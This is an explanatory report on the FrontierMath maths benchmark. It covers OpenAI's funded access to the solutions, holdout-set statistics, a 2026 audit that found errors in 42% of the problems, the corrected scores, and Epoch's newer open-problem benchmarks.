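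Epoch's GPT-5 experiment provides an estimate of the two parts. A problem that a model solves with probability q contributes q(1 − q) to the run-to-run variance. A second attempt raises the chance of solving that problem at least once by the same amount, from q to q + q(1 − q). The average run-to-run variance per problem therefore equals pass@2 minus pass@1, which Epoch measured as 5.4 percentage points, or 0.054. The total variance per problem for a score of 29% is 0.29 × 0.71, or about 0.21, so unlimited runs would remove about a quarter of it. If the same proportion holds for GPT-5.4 Pro, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect would fall from 21 points to about 18.

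### No published split for o3

In January 2025, a reader of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* asked Besiroglu whether Epoch had tested any of OpenAI's models on the holdout set, and what the results were. Epoch does not appear to have published separate holdout results for o3, the model that started the dispute, or for GPT-5.5 or later models.

Epoch AI came closest to answering this in a footnote to its October 2025 article on Gemini, where it wrote that it had not observed statistically significant differences between the two parts for OpenAI's models. It had tested o3 six months earlier, so the statement presumably covers that model.

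But the test was very weak for a model at o3's level. o3 solved about 29 of the 290 private problems. If access made no difference and the two parts were equally hard, about five of those 29 would be from the holdout set. The result would have been significant only if one or none were. If OpenAI's access had doubled o3's success rate from 5.5% to 11%, o3 would have solved about 26 of the 237 problems OpenAI had access to and 3 of the 53 held-out problems, and Epoch would have seen no significant difference.

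The holdout set cannot settle the original question about the 25.2% score, because OpenAI got that result in December 2024, before the holdout set existed, with a version of o3 that it never released.

### Comparing OpenAI's gap with other companies'

Epoch could account for the uneven difficulty of the two parts by comparing OpenAI's models with those of Google and Anthropic, which have only the twelve public samples. If Google's and Anthropic's models also do worse on the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, those problems are probably harder, and OpenAI's access may have had no effect. If their models do equally well on both parts, difficulty is a much less likely explanation for GPT-5.4 Pro's ten-point gap.

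The gaps for OpenAI and Google models both include the difference in difficulty, but only the OpenAI gap also includes the effect of access. Subtracting the Google gap from the OpenAI gap leaves the effect of access, plus sampling error. Economists study new laws the same way, by comparing the change in a state that passed a law with the change in a state that did not.

Epoch already has the data to check whether the Tier 4 holdout is easier than the rest of the tier. For example, it reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% on Tier 4, which is nine problems. If seven of the nine were held out, the model would have solved 35% of the held-out problems and 7% of the others. That would confirm that the holdout is easier, because Google had no solutions to either part. If the nine were spread evenly, the results of OpenAI's models would be harder to explain.

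Epoch does not appear to have published the split for this model or for any other from Google or Anthropic. Its Deep Think article gives only totals, 29% and 10%, although it discusses both OpenAI's access and the holdout results of OpenAI's models. The split is the most useful figure missing from the dispute, and Epoch could produce it by counting results it has already collected, without revealing anything about the problems.

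The comparison would mainly correct for difficulty and add only a little precision. Its standard error depends on how often only one of the two models solves a problem. If that happens on a fifth of the problems in Tiers 1–3, the standard error is about 6.8 points, slightly below the 7.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro alone. In Tier 4 it would be about 13 points, so only a very large effect would be detectable. Averaging over several models from each side would improve precision and reduce the risk that one company's model happened to be strong in a topic common in the holdout.

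Comparing which problems different models solve gives some indirect evidence about whether OpenAI's models had learned the solutions. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled all its results on the base set and sorted the runs into six groups, mostly by model. At least one run had solved 165 of the 290 problems, and 140 of those had been solved in two or more groups. Epoch concluded that even models from different developers do not have very different skills. If OpenAI's models had learned many of the solutions, they would probably have solved many problems that other models could not.

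However, three of the six groups came entirely from OpenAI models, and only one, a single run of Deep Think, came entirely from another company. Much of the overlap is therefore between OpenAI models. The main exception to the overlap was also an OpenAI system, ChatGPT Agent, which solved 14 problems that no other model did. Epoch's explanation is that ChatGPT Agent could search the web. Epoch could test this explanation by counting how many of the 14 problems were held out. If OpenAI's access to the other problems played no part, about three should be. Even a count of zero would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

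### What the results rule out

The holdout results are good evidence against large-scale memorisation. Suppose a model can solve 42% of the problems without memorisation and has also memorised the solutions to some of the 237. If it has memorised half of them, it will score 71% on the 237, 29 points above its holdout score, and the test would detect that gap about 97% of the time. If it has memorised a quarter, the gap will be between 14 and 15 points, and the test would detect it about half the time. If it has memorised a tenth, the gap will be about 6 points, and the test would nearly always miss it.

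The models' failures on problems whose solutions OpenAI had are simpler evidence against large-scale memorisation than a comparison with the holdout. GPT-5.4 Pro failed about 114 of the 237 such problems in Tiers 1–3 and 21 of the 28 in Tier 4. GPT-5.2 Pro failed 23 of the same 28. A model that had learned the solutions in training would not fail so many, however easy or hard the held-out problems are. In Tier 4, access to the solutions can explain at most five of GPT-5.2 Pro's successes and seven of GPT-5.4 Pro's, because they solved no other problems outside the holdout.

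Two small episodes suggest that the models work problems out for themselves. GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by Joel Hass, who studies low-dimensional topology and geometry, and then solved a different, harder formulation that he suggested, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also found that several models had given the correct answer to a misprinted public sample problem as it was printed. The sample's solution was public, so a model that relied on memory would more likely have given the intended answer. Epoch could test this more systematically by changing a number in each of the problems OpenAI has and checking whether the scores fall.

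Tuning against the test is much harder to rule out. The holdout would detect a five-point gain from picking the luckiest of twenty versions only about one time in ten. If the chosen version really is better at this kind of mathematics, it will also do better on the held-out problems, and that part of the gain won't appear in the gap between the two scores.

The same applies to the indirect uses that people worried about in January 2025, such as training on practice problems modelled on the solutions. The same pool of mathematicians wrote the held-out problems to the same specifications, so many of them probably need similar techniques, and the practice would raise scores on both the held-out problems and the rest. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI could even choose practice topics from the held-out problem statements. Training with a grader chosen using the solutions would also raise both scores.

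A model that improved in this way can solve more problems of the FrontierMath type, including ones OpenAI has never had. Its score would mislead only someone who took it as a measure of general mathematical ability. To check whether the score overstates that ability, one would have to compare OpenAI's models with others on hard problems written by people with no connection to FrontierMath.

The holdout also doesn't reveal shortcuts unrelated to OpenAI's access, because any company's model can use them as easily on held-out problems as on the others. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI reports that the problem's author had not known about the preprint. In another case, a contributor believed that a formula his problem relied on had never appeared in the literature, until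 a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten. Jay Pantone, a combinatorics researcher, found that models had solved two of his problems with numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

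## The 2026 audit that found errors in 42% of the problems

Every FrontierMath score depends on Epoch's stored answers being right. On 12 June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version of the benchmark, v2, after finding errors in 42% of the problems.

### The early estimates

Epoch's earlier estimates were far lower. Reviewers found errors in 5% of a sample at the launch, and Besiroglu gave a figure of 10% a month later. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gave an estimate of 7% for the original release, counting fatally ambiguous statements, wrong answer keys and faulty checking scripts. Epoch expected the share to fall as it fixed the errors it found.

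If the true rate was about 42%, the reviewers who found errors in 5% of their sample caught roughly one in eight of the flawed problems. A reviewer can follow every step of a finished solution and still miss an error in the final count, because finding it may mean redoing a calculation that took the author days. Results from the models of 2024 didn't expose the errors either, because the models failed 98% of the problems and a correct answer that the grader rejected looked like another failure.

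That changed as the models improved. In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One fault was in the grading program, so Epoch AI could regrade the models' saved answers, and GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 each gained one correct answer. The other was in the problem statement, so Epoch AI had to give the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on the tier. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 on its high setting solved it. The two corrections raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score by about four percentage points.

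### The AI-assisted review

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on the benchmark's page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review.

A month later, Epoch AI released v2 with these changes:

| | v1 | Corrected | Removed | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
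| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The 147 faulty problems make up 42% of the original 350. The error rate was similar in Tiers 1–3 (43%) and Tier 4 (38%). Epoch removed more than a third of the faulty problems in Tier 4 but only 4% of those in Tiers 1–3. The research-level problems in Tier 4 seem to have been harder to repair.

The final count was also higher than the one in May. The May count, a third of 350, was about 117 flags, and Epoch thought some of those were false alarms, so it must have found at least 30 more errors before the release.

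Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced v2, calls the errors "small but critical". Epoch does not appear to have published how many were in the problem statements, the answers or the grading programs. It also does not appear to have said which models did the review, who checked the flags, or whether the original authors approved the corrections.

It is also unclear whether Epoch AI showed the solutions to any company's model, and on what data terms. An ordinary test sends a company only the questions, but a model that checks a worked solution has to receive the solution as well. Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with other parties, so it presumably needed consent if it used a model on Anthropic's or Google's servers. If it used a model on OpenAI's servers and included the holdout set, it sent OpenAI the solutions it was withholding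 from OpenAI.

Epoch could have avoided both problems by running an openly available model on servers it trusted, as it had done when testing DeepSeek's model. It could also have asked models only to solve the problems, then compared their answers with the stored ones on its own machines. This would not have revealed any solutions, and a mathematician could have checked the key wherever several strong models agreed on a different answer.

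Comparing answers in this way misses errors that the models share with the author. It can also bias the benchmark in the models' favor. A reviewer who wrongly accepts a model's argument will replace a correct answer with the model's mistake, and every later model that makes the same mistake will get credit for it. Thorough human review should keep such cases rare, but outsiders can't tell how rare without a published method.

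### Scores before and after the correction

Epoch AI found that all scores were higher on v2, while the ranking of the models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consulting agency Digital Applied, collects Tier 4 scores from several sources, including the benchmark aggregator LM Council. The table adds a later score from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model. The v2 percentages match the whole numbers of problems in the last column.

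| Model | Developer | Tier 4, v1 | Tier 4, v2 | Probable count on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | – | 56.1% | 23 of 41 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | OpenAI | 35.4% | 72.5% | 29 of 40 |
| AI co-mathematician | Google | 48% | 75.6% | 31 of 41 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | – | 78.0% | 32 of 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | – | 87.8% | 36 of 41 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 98% | 40 of 41 |

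GPT-5.5's score doubled. Digital Applied attributes this mostly to the corrected answers, which seems right, but the corrections probably don't explain the whole increase. Of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, Epoch removed seven and corrected at most twelve, so at least 29 stayed the same. GPT-5.5 solved 17 problems on v1. Even if all 17 were among the unchanged 29, it solved about 59% of the sound problems, and at that rate it would have scored about the same on v2.

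The correction therefore accounts for roughly 24 of the 37 points. For it to explain the whole rise, GPT-5.5 would have had to solve all twelve corrected problems and solve again every problem it had solved before. Chance or different test settings could explain the rest, especially since the two scores may come from different testers.

The same calculation fits Google's system better. It solved 23 problems on v1, or 79% of the 29 unchanged problems, and scored 76% on v2. On v1, it ran without the computation limits applied to the other models.

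GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, where each problem is worth 2.4 points, so a better model could gain at most one problem and could easily lose one by chance. Tiers 1–3 had slightly more room for improvement in June, when Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro each scored about 87%, missing around 36 of the 285 private problems. Some of those misses could come from errors that the audit overlooked. As of 17 November, Epoch AI had listed no further corrections.

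Models still have plenty of harder mathematics to attempt. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 unsolved problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero.

### What v1 scores meant

The 2024 and 2025 scores came from a test with many wrong answers, so their levels are not comparable with scores on v2. Digital Applied makes that comparison when it calls the rise from under 2% at launch to Fable 5's 88% a fortyfold improvement. The launch score also covered only the base set, because Tier 4 did not exist yet.

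If, as a rough approximation, no model ever got credit for a faulty problem, then a model could have solved only 162 to 172 problems in the private base set, depending on how many of the faulty ones were among the ten public samples. The highest possible score would have been between 56% and 59%.

On that assumption, GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 50% in March 2026 was already close to the maximum possible. It had answered 145 problems correctly, or 84% to 90% of those without errors. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 87% on v2 three months later, so much of the apparent increase on Tiers 1–3 may have come from the correction.

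The error rate also means that Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of what models could solve may have reflected errors in the benchmark more than the limits of the models. Epoch combined the results of many runs, allowed for further gains from repeated attempts, and estimated a cap of 70%. That left about 87 problems out of reach, fewer than the number of faulty problems in the private set. The 165 problems that models had solved by then could have been nearly all the sound ones.

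GPT-5 failed a hundred times on each of ten unsolved problems, many of which were probably faulty too. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence that answers are hard to guess, because on the faulty ones the grader would have rejected a true answer reached by a shortcut.

The 29 or so problems that o3 solved in Epoch's test are 17% or 18% of the problems without errors. If the 180 problems that OpenAI used in December 2024 had the same error rate, o3's 25.2% score on them would correspond to about 44%. Both scores would then rise by a similar factor, so the correction would do little to explain the gap between OpenAI's result and Epoch's.

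These conversions are upper limits because some models must have received credit for faulty problems, for example by correctly guessing what an ambiguous statement meant or by making the same mistake as the problem's author.

Epoch does not appear to have rescored o3 on v2. It could regrade o3's old answers to problems where only the answer key or grading program changed, as it did in January for a Tier 4 problem, but it would have to rerun the model on problems whose wording changed.

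Comparisons with people have the same problem. According to Digital Applied, about 40 exceptional undergraduates and experts at an MIT competition averaged 19% on 23 problems from Tiers 1–3 and together solved 35%, or eight problems. If 42% of the 23 problems were faulty, only about 13 were sound, and the participants together solved about 60% of those. Digital Applied concludes that today's models are well above the human level, which is probably true, but it compares people's results on v1 with models' results on v2.

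### What the wrong answers suggest about memorisation

The errors also provide a test of whether OpenAI's models had memorised the answers. Epoch has not made this argument, and it is only an inference from the published scores. A model that had memorised the stored answers would have repeated the wrong ones too, gaining credit for them on v1 and losing it on v2.

In a hypothetical test of 100 problems, 42 of the stored answers are wrong, and the tester later corrects them. A model that can solve 80% of the problems and has memorised nothing scores about 46 before the correction and 80 after it. A model that can solve only 40% but has memorised 50 of the stored answers, including 21 wrong ones, scores about 62 before the correction and 49 after it, if it keeps giving the memorised answers.

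GPT-5.5's results look like those of a model that had memorised nothing. It gained about twelve problems on Tier 4, while the system from Google, which had no access to the private solutions, gained about eight. GPT-5.5 is also unlikely to have learned the corrected answers in training, because it already had a published score in April, two months before Epoch released them.

Epoch found that the models' rankings stayed similar on v2, which also suggests that memorised answers did not make up much of the OpenAI models' scores. If they had, those models would have fallen behind Anthropic's and Google's.

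This is fairly good evidence against large-scale memorisation, but its strength depends on how many answers changed. When Epoch corrected a misprint in a statement and kept the answer, a model that had memorised the answer would be right on both versions, while a model that had worked through the misprinted problem would go from wrong to right. Without a count of the changed answers, nobody can say how far a memorising model's score would have fallen. The Tier 4 result would also mean little if most of the twelve corrected problems were in the holdout set, since OpenAI had no answers to those.

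The evidence about other ways of using the solutions is weaker still. A model could learn the right method from a worked solution with an error in its last line, then get the correct answer by avoiding that error. The scores also don't show whether OpenAI tuned its models against the benchmark. A model picked for its v1 score would probably be good at the problems without errors, and would then do well on the corrected ones too.

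Epoch could run a much more direct test with records it already has. For each problem with a wrong stored answer, it could compare how often OpenAI's models gave exactly that answer on v1 with how often Google's and Anthropic's models did. The answers are often very large numbers, so a model is unlikely to match a wrong one by chance. A model might make the same mistake as the problem's author, but other companies' models should do that about as often. If OpenAI's models matched the wrong answers far more often, and only on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, memorisation would be the obvious explanation.

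### The holdout set after the correction

Epoch AI does not appear to have said whether OpenAI received the corrected solutions. Under the contract terms published in 2025, OpenAI may well be entitled to those for problems outside the holdout set.

If OpenAI did not receive the corrections, Epoch gained a second, larger holdout. Assuming the errors were evenly spread, OpenAI had the v1 solutions to about 100 of the corrected problems in Tiers 1–3. Where the answer changed, it would have the wrong one. That could triple the number of problems in those tiers for which OpenAI lacks the right answer, although it would still know the intended methods.

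The original holdout in Tiers 1–3 now has between 48 and 53 problems, depending on which five Epoch removed. Epoch does not appear to have published separate holdout scores for any model on v2, or to have recalculated the ones from v1. The errors could have distorted the v1 scores, because a faulty answer key lowers the score on whichever part of the benchmark contains the problem. If the holdout had five or six more faulty problems than an even spread would give it, that could explain GPT-5.4 Pro's entire ten-point gap on Tiers 1–3.

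GPT-6 Astra's 98% on Tier 4 is some evidence of how it did on the holdout, even without a separate score. In a single run, one miss gives 98% only if the set has at least 40 problems, and OpenAI had the statements of no more than 30 in v1. So the test probably covered all 41 private problems, including the held-out ones, with Epoch's help. In that case, the model solved all of the held-out problems or all but one, and access to the other solutions can explain very little of its score. The 98% could also be an average of several runs on a smaller set, which would not be evidence about the holdout.

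According to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra benchmarks explained*, the model also scored 83% on Tier 4 without writing out any reasoning. If this test also covered all 41 problems, the model missed only seven, so it must have solved at least 6 of the held-out problems if 13 remain, or at least 13 if all 20 do. OpenAI was never given the solutions to those, so the model either worked them out internally or remembered answers it had learned some other way, for instance from records of earlier tests.

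## How Epoch has handled funding and access since the dispute

In January 2025, Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information without waiting to be asked. In June its director, Sevilla, wrote in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that OpenAI's position as the only AI company with access to FrontierMath had "diminished confidence" in its models' results. He said Epoch would keep ownership of its future benchmarks and give AI companies equitable access to them, for example by publishing the problems or by selling access to any company. It would also name the funders whenever it released a benchmark.

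Sevilla also explained that some of the 2024 contributors had known about OpenAI's funding because Epoch told those who explicitly asked. This suggests that its staff would answer the question but did not volunteer the information, and a mathematician who took Epoch for an independent nonprofit had little reason to ask.

### Tier 4 and the public notices

The commitment to keep ownership and share access did not cover Tier 4, which OpenAI had already commissioned. Epoch completed Tier 4 in the summer of 2025 with OpenAI's funding, and OpenAI got exclusive access to more than half of the problems.

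This time, mathematicians who went to the Berkeley symposium could learn about OpenAI's funding and access beforehand. On the event's website, under the heading "Supported by OpenAI", Epoch AI thanked the company for its financial support and wrote that OpenAI had access to the FrontierMath datasets "for evaluations", except for some held-out problems. For those who attended, that largely answers the complaint about uninformed contributors. But the notice doesn't cover who owns the problems, and "for evaluations" could include the use in development that worried critics such as plex. Epoch had also begun looking for Tier 4 authors in December 2024, before it explained OpenAI's access, and the website doesn't show what it told those early recruits.

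Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's support and exclusive access on the pages with FrontierMath scores, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement there. The main FrontierMath page has only a line about the support. Epoch AI has given more detail when announcing some results for OpenAI's models. With GPT-5.4 Pro's record score, for instance, it listed how many problems and solutions OpenAI had, and gave separate scores for the held-out problems and the rest.

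The funding is no longer secret, but OpenAI still has exclusive access. Epoch AI repeated the notice when it released the corrected version in June 2026. Other companies can't simply buy the same access from Epoch, because OpenAI owns the problems. This access gives OpenAI less of an advantage than it once did, since models from several companies now solve most of the benchmark.

### Tests for OpenAI's competitors

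OpenAI's competitors can pay Epoch to test their models. In July 2025, xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4 and also supplied credits for the computation. Epoch states that it did not sign a non-disclosure agreement and that it publishes all results, regardless of how the model performs.

Grok 4 solved one of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 2%. Eight of its attempts ran into network errors, and Epoch generally counted such attempts as wrong because it was short of time. This probably made little difference, since a model that solves one problem in 40 is unlikely to solve any of the other eight. xAI is unlikely to have wanted to pay for a score of 2%, so its publication is some evidence that Epoch was free to report what it found.

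xAI also commissioned a longer assessment, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, which praises the model's skill at long calculations but calls some of the charts in xAI's launch post misleading. xAI had reported scores on school competitions for a version of Grok 4 that could run Python, although the organisers write the problems for people working by hand. One 2025 problem asks how many triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. That takes some number theory on paper, but a short program can simply count them. xAI had also graded its model's answers to a proof competition itself, without much explanation of how. (Epoch added that other companies do the same.)

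The arrangement with xAI avoids most of what people objected to in the OpenAI contract. The payment was public, an outsider ran the test, and xAI got no solutions. But Epoch advertises such evaluations as a service to AI developers, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the companies it judges.

Google accepted stricter conditions for its AI co-mathematician, a system that divides a research project among many AI agents. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues report in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) that Epoch's staff entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers themselves. The developers could not see the problems or the system's work on them during the test, although the problems presumably passed through Google's computers. OpenAI, by contrast, had run its own test of o3 in December 2024.

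The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, including three that no earlier system had solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on, had scored 19%, or about nine problems. The developers could not have tuned the system against private problems they had never seen, so the gain is more convincing than a company's own figure would be. It is still unclear how much of the gain came from the system's design and how much from extra computation. Epoch's usual token limit did not apply, and the system could work on a problem for up to 48 hours. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the system probably cost more to run than those Epoch had tested before, but they give no figure. Most outsiders can't repeat the test because Google has released the system to only a limited group.

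### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch's two newer benchmarks avoid the question of who has the answers by using problems nobody has solved. The earlier one, FrontierMath: Open Problems, began in January 2026 with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July. Epoch owns it, and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences gave a grant for it.

Epoch can grade an unsolved problem if a correct answer is easy to check. One of the problems asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians expected such a grid to exist, but nobody had found one. A program can check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes a moment on an ordinary computer.

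Epoch AI calls these checking programs verifiers. Some problems are harder to check because they ask for a method that works for every whole number. For those problems, according to Epoch, the verifier runs the proposed method on numbers that have no known solution and are too large for a brute-force search. Success on these numbers is strong evidence that the method works in general, but not proof.

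Epoch publishes the problems and sells access to the verifiers. It has committed to selling this access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". If a buyer's system solves a problem, the buyer must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed it, and all three share the right to publish the solution. Mathematicians who contributed problems in 2024 had no such assurance.

As of late November 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer, according to Epoch AI. So OpenAI is again the only AI company with access to part of a FrontierMath benchmark, although this time its competitors can buy the same access. The verifiers give it an advantage because a company that has them can automatically check thousands of proposed answers, or reward a model in training for finding correct ones. Other companies have to send their answers to Epoch or write their own checking programs, which is easy for the Hadamard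 matrix problem but requires specialised software for some others.

This matters less than access to the original FrontierMath solutions, because a verifier doesn't contain an answer that a model could memorise. Tuning against the test is also less of a worry, because a company that keeps adjusting its system until it solves an open problem has still solved it.

Epoch retires each problem once somebody has solved it, so the benchmark does not produce a percentage that readers could compare between models. It is also hard to establish how much of a solution came from humans and how much from AI. In August 2026, a researcher at Anthropic reported a Hadamard matrix of order 668 and credited three people and the company's model Claude. Epoch provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI. The same month, it marked a famous algebra problem as solved by humans, because one of the people who solved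 it with AI had said that nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. In September, Epoch introduced the label "human + AI" and applied it to several problems.

Epoch AI relies heavily on the solvers' own accounts for these labels. Anyone can check the matrix, but outsiders have to trust a company about how much its staff helped, how many attempts failed and how much computation it used. In June, Epoch also stopped displaying unsuccessful AI attempts on its website.

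The design also doesn't remove the risk of faulty grading. In July 2026, Epoch withdrew two problems because their verifiers did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems are unsolvable as posed, and a verifier usually can't confirm that what a problem asks for doesn't exist.

### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch announced on 1 September 2026, gives no company special access. The problems, the software for running the test and the program that checks the answers are all public. The problems are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's questions, chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult from the 652 that were still unsolved.

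A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A false statement is still a usable problem, because a disproof counts as a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom consider checking proofs in Lean more reliable than using the verifiers, which need separate code for each problem and sometimes accept numerical evidence in place of a proof.

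Each model gets one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. These rules specify in advance most of the details that outsiders could not find out about o3's 25.2% score, including the number of attempts, the tools and the cost.

GPT-6 Astra scored 3% in the first round with two solutions, which cost $218 and $247. It had also solved a third problem. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch had measured its spending at an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Once Epoch knew the real prices, it recalculated the cost of every attempt and disallowed the third solution, which had cost $405, lowering the score from 4% to 3%. The correction was imperfect because Astra had planned its work around an incorrect budget display,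 but Adamczewski and Bloom explain all of this, so readers can judge it.

The disallowed solution was to a question that Erdős first asked in 1931. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős asked whether the largest member of any set of n whole numbers with this property must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that it does not have to be.

Epoch also gave Astra many extra attempts with larger budgets, which do not count toward its score. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of over $220,000. Epoch does not appear to have said who paid for this computation.

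The repeated attempts are also some evidence that the model was not reproducing a proof from its training data. It solved one problem six times and another four times, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments for each problem. A model that had memorised a single proof would probably have produced the same argument every time.

The low scores may understate what the models can do. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved with an 18-page proof. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to build up a result that the 18-page proof could cite. A model could find a correct argument and still run out of money before translating it into Lean.

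Solutions have come quickly since September. According to Epoch AI, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The count includes solutions by anyone, at any cost, so it isn't a score under the benchmark's rules. OpenAI published Lean proofs, so others can check that they are correct.

Published proofs will eventually reach the training data of new models, so contamination will become a problem here too. Epoch plans to leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ends and to compare all models on the remaining ones. This works only for public proofs. A company could solve a problem privately and train its next model on the proof, and that model would then get credit for a problem whose solution was in its training data. There is no evidence that any company has done this, and none of the models tested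 by late October had a published training cutoff later than June 2026.

### Income from the companies it tests

Epoch still does paid work for the companies whose models it tests. Its list of collaborations includes three projects each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The OpenAI projects are the development of FrontierMath, a verifier for Open Problems and, in 2026, a "FrontierMath Data Audit". The Google DeepMind projects include the co-mathematician test.

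OpenAI seems to have paid for the audit that corrected the benchmark. The notice on the corrected version mentions that OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, but not that it funded the audit. Epoch has disclosed the payment elsewhere, but a reader of the new scores could easily miss it. There is no sign that the audit favoured OpenAI, since all the models' scores rose and an Anthropic model scored highest. But the payment makes it more likely that OpenAI received the corrected solutions to the problems outside the holdout set.

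The list does not include the amounts for these projects, so outsiders can't tell how much Epoch would lose if one of the companies stopped hiring it. Epoch says it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants and that it spends the profit mainly on its public data and independent reports. Losing a large customer could therefore reduce the work Epoch does that doesn't depend on any company's approval.

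Epoch also depends on the companies for early access to their models. In June 2025, Sevilla was unsure whether to accept such access, because a non-disclosure agreement might stop Epoch from publishing what it learned. Epoch has since tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra before their release. Epoch said whether it had signed a non-disclosure agreement for Grok 4, but it does not appear to have done so for either of these tests, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI could have blocked a result. Epoch did publish some results that OpenAI might have preferred to leave out, including GPT-5.4 Pro's lower score on the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3.
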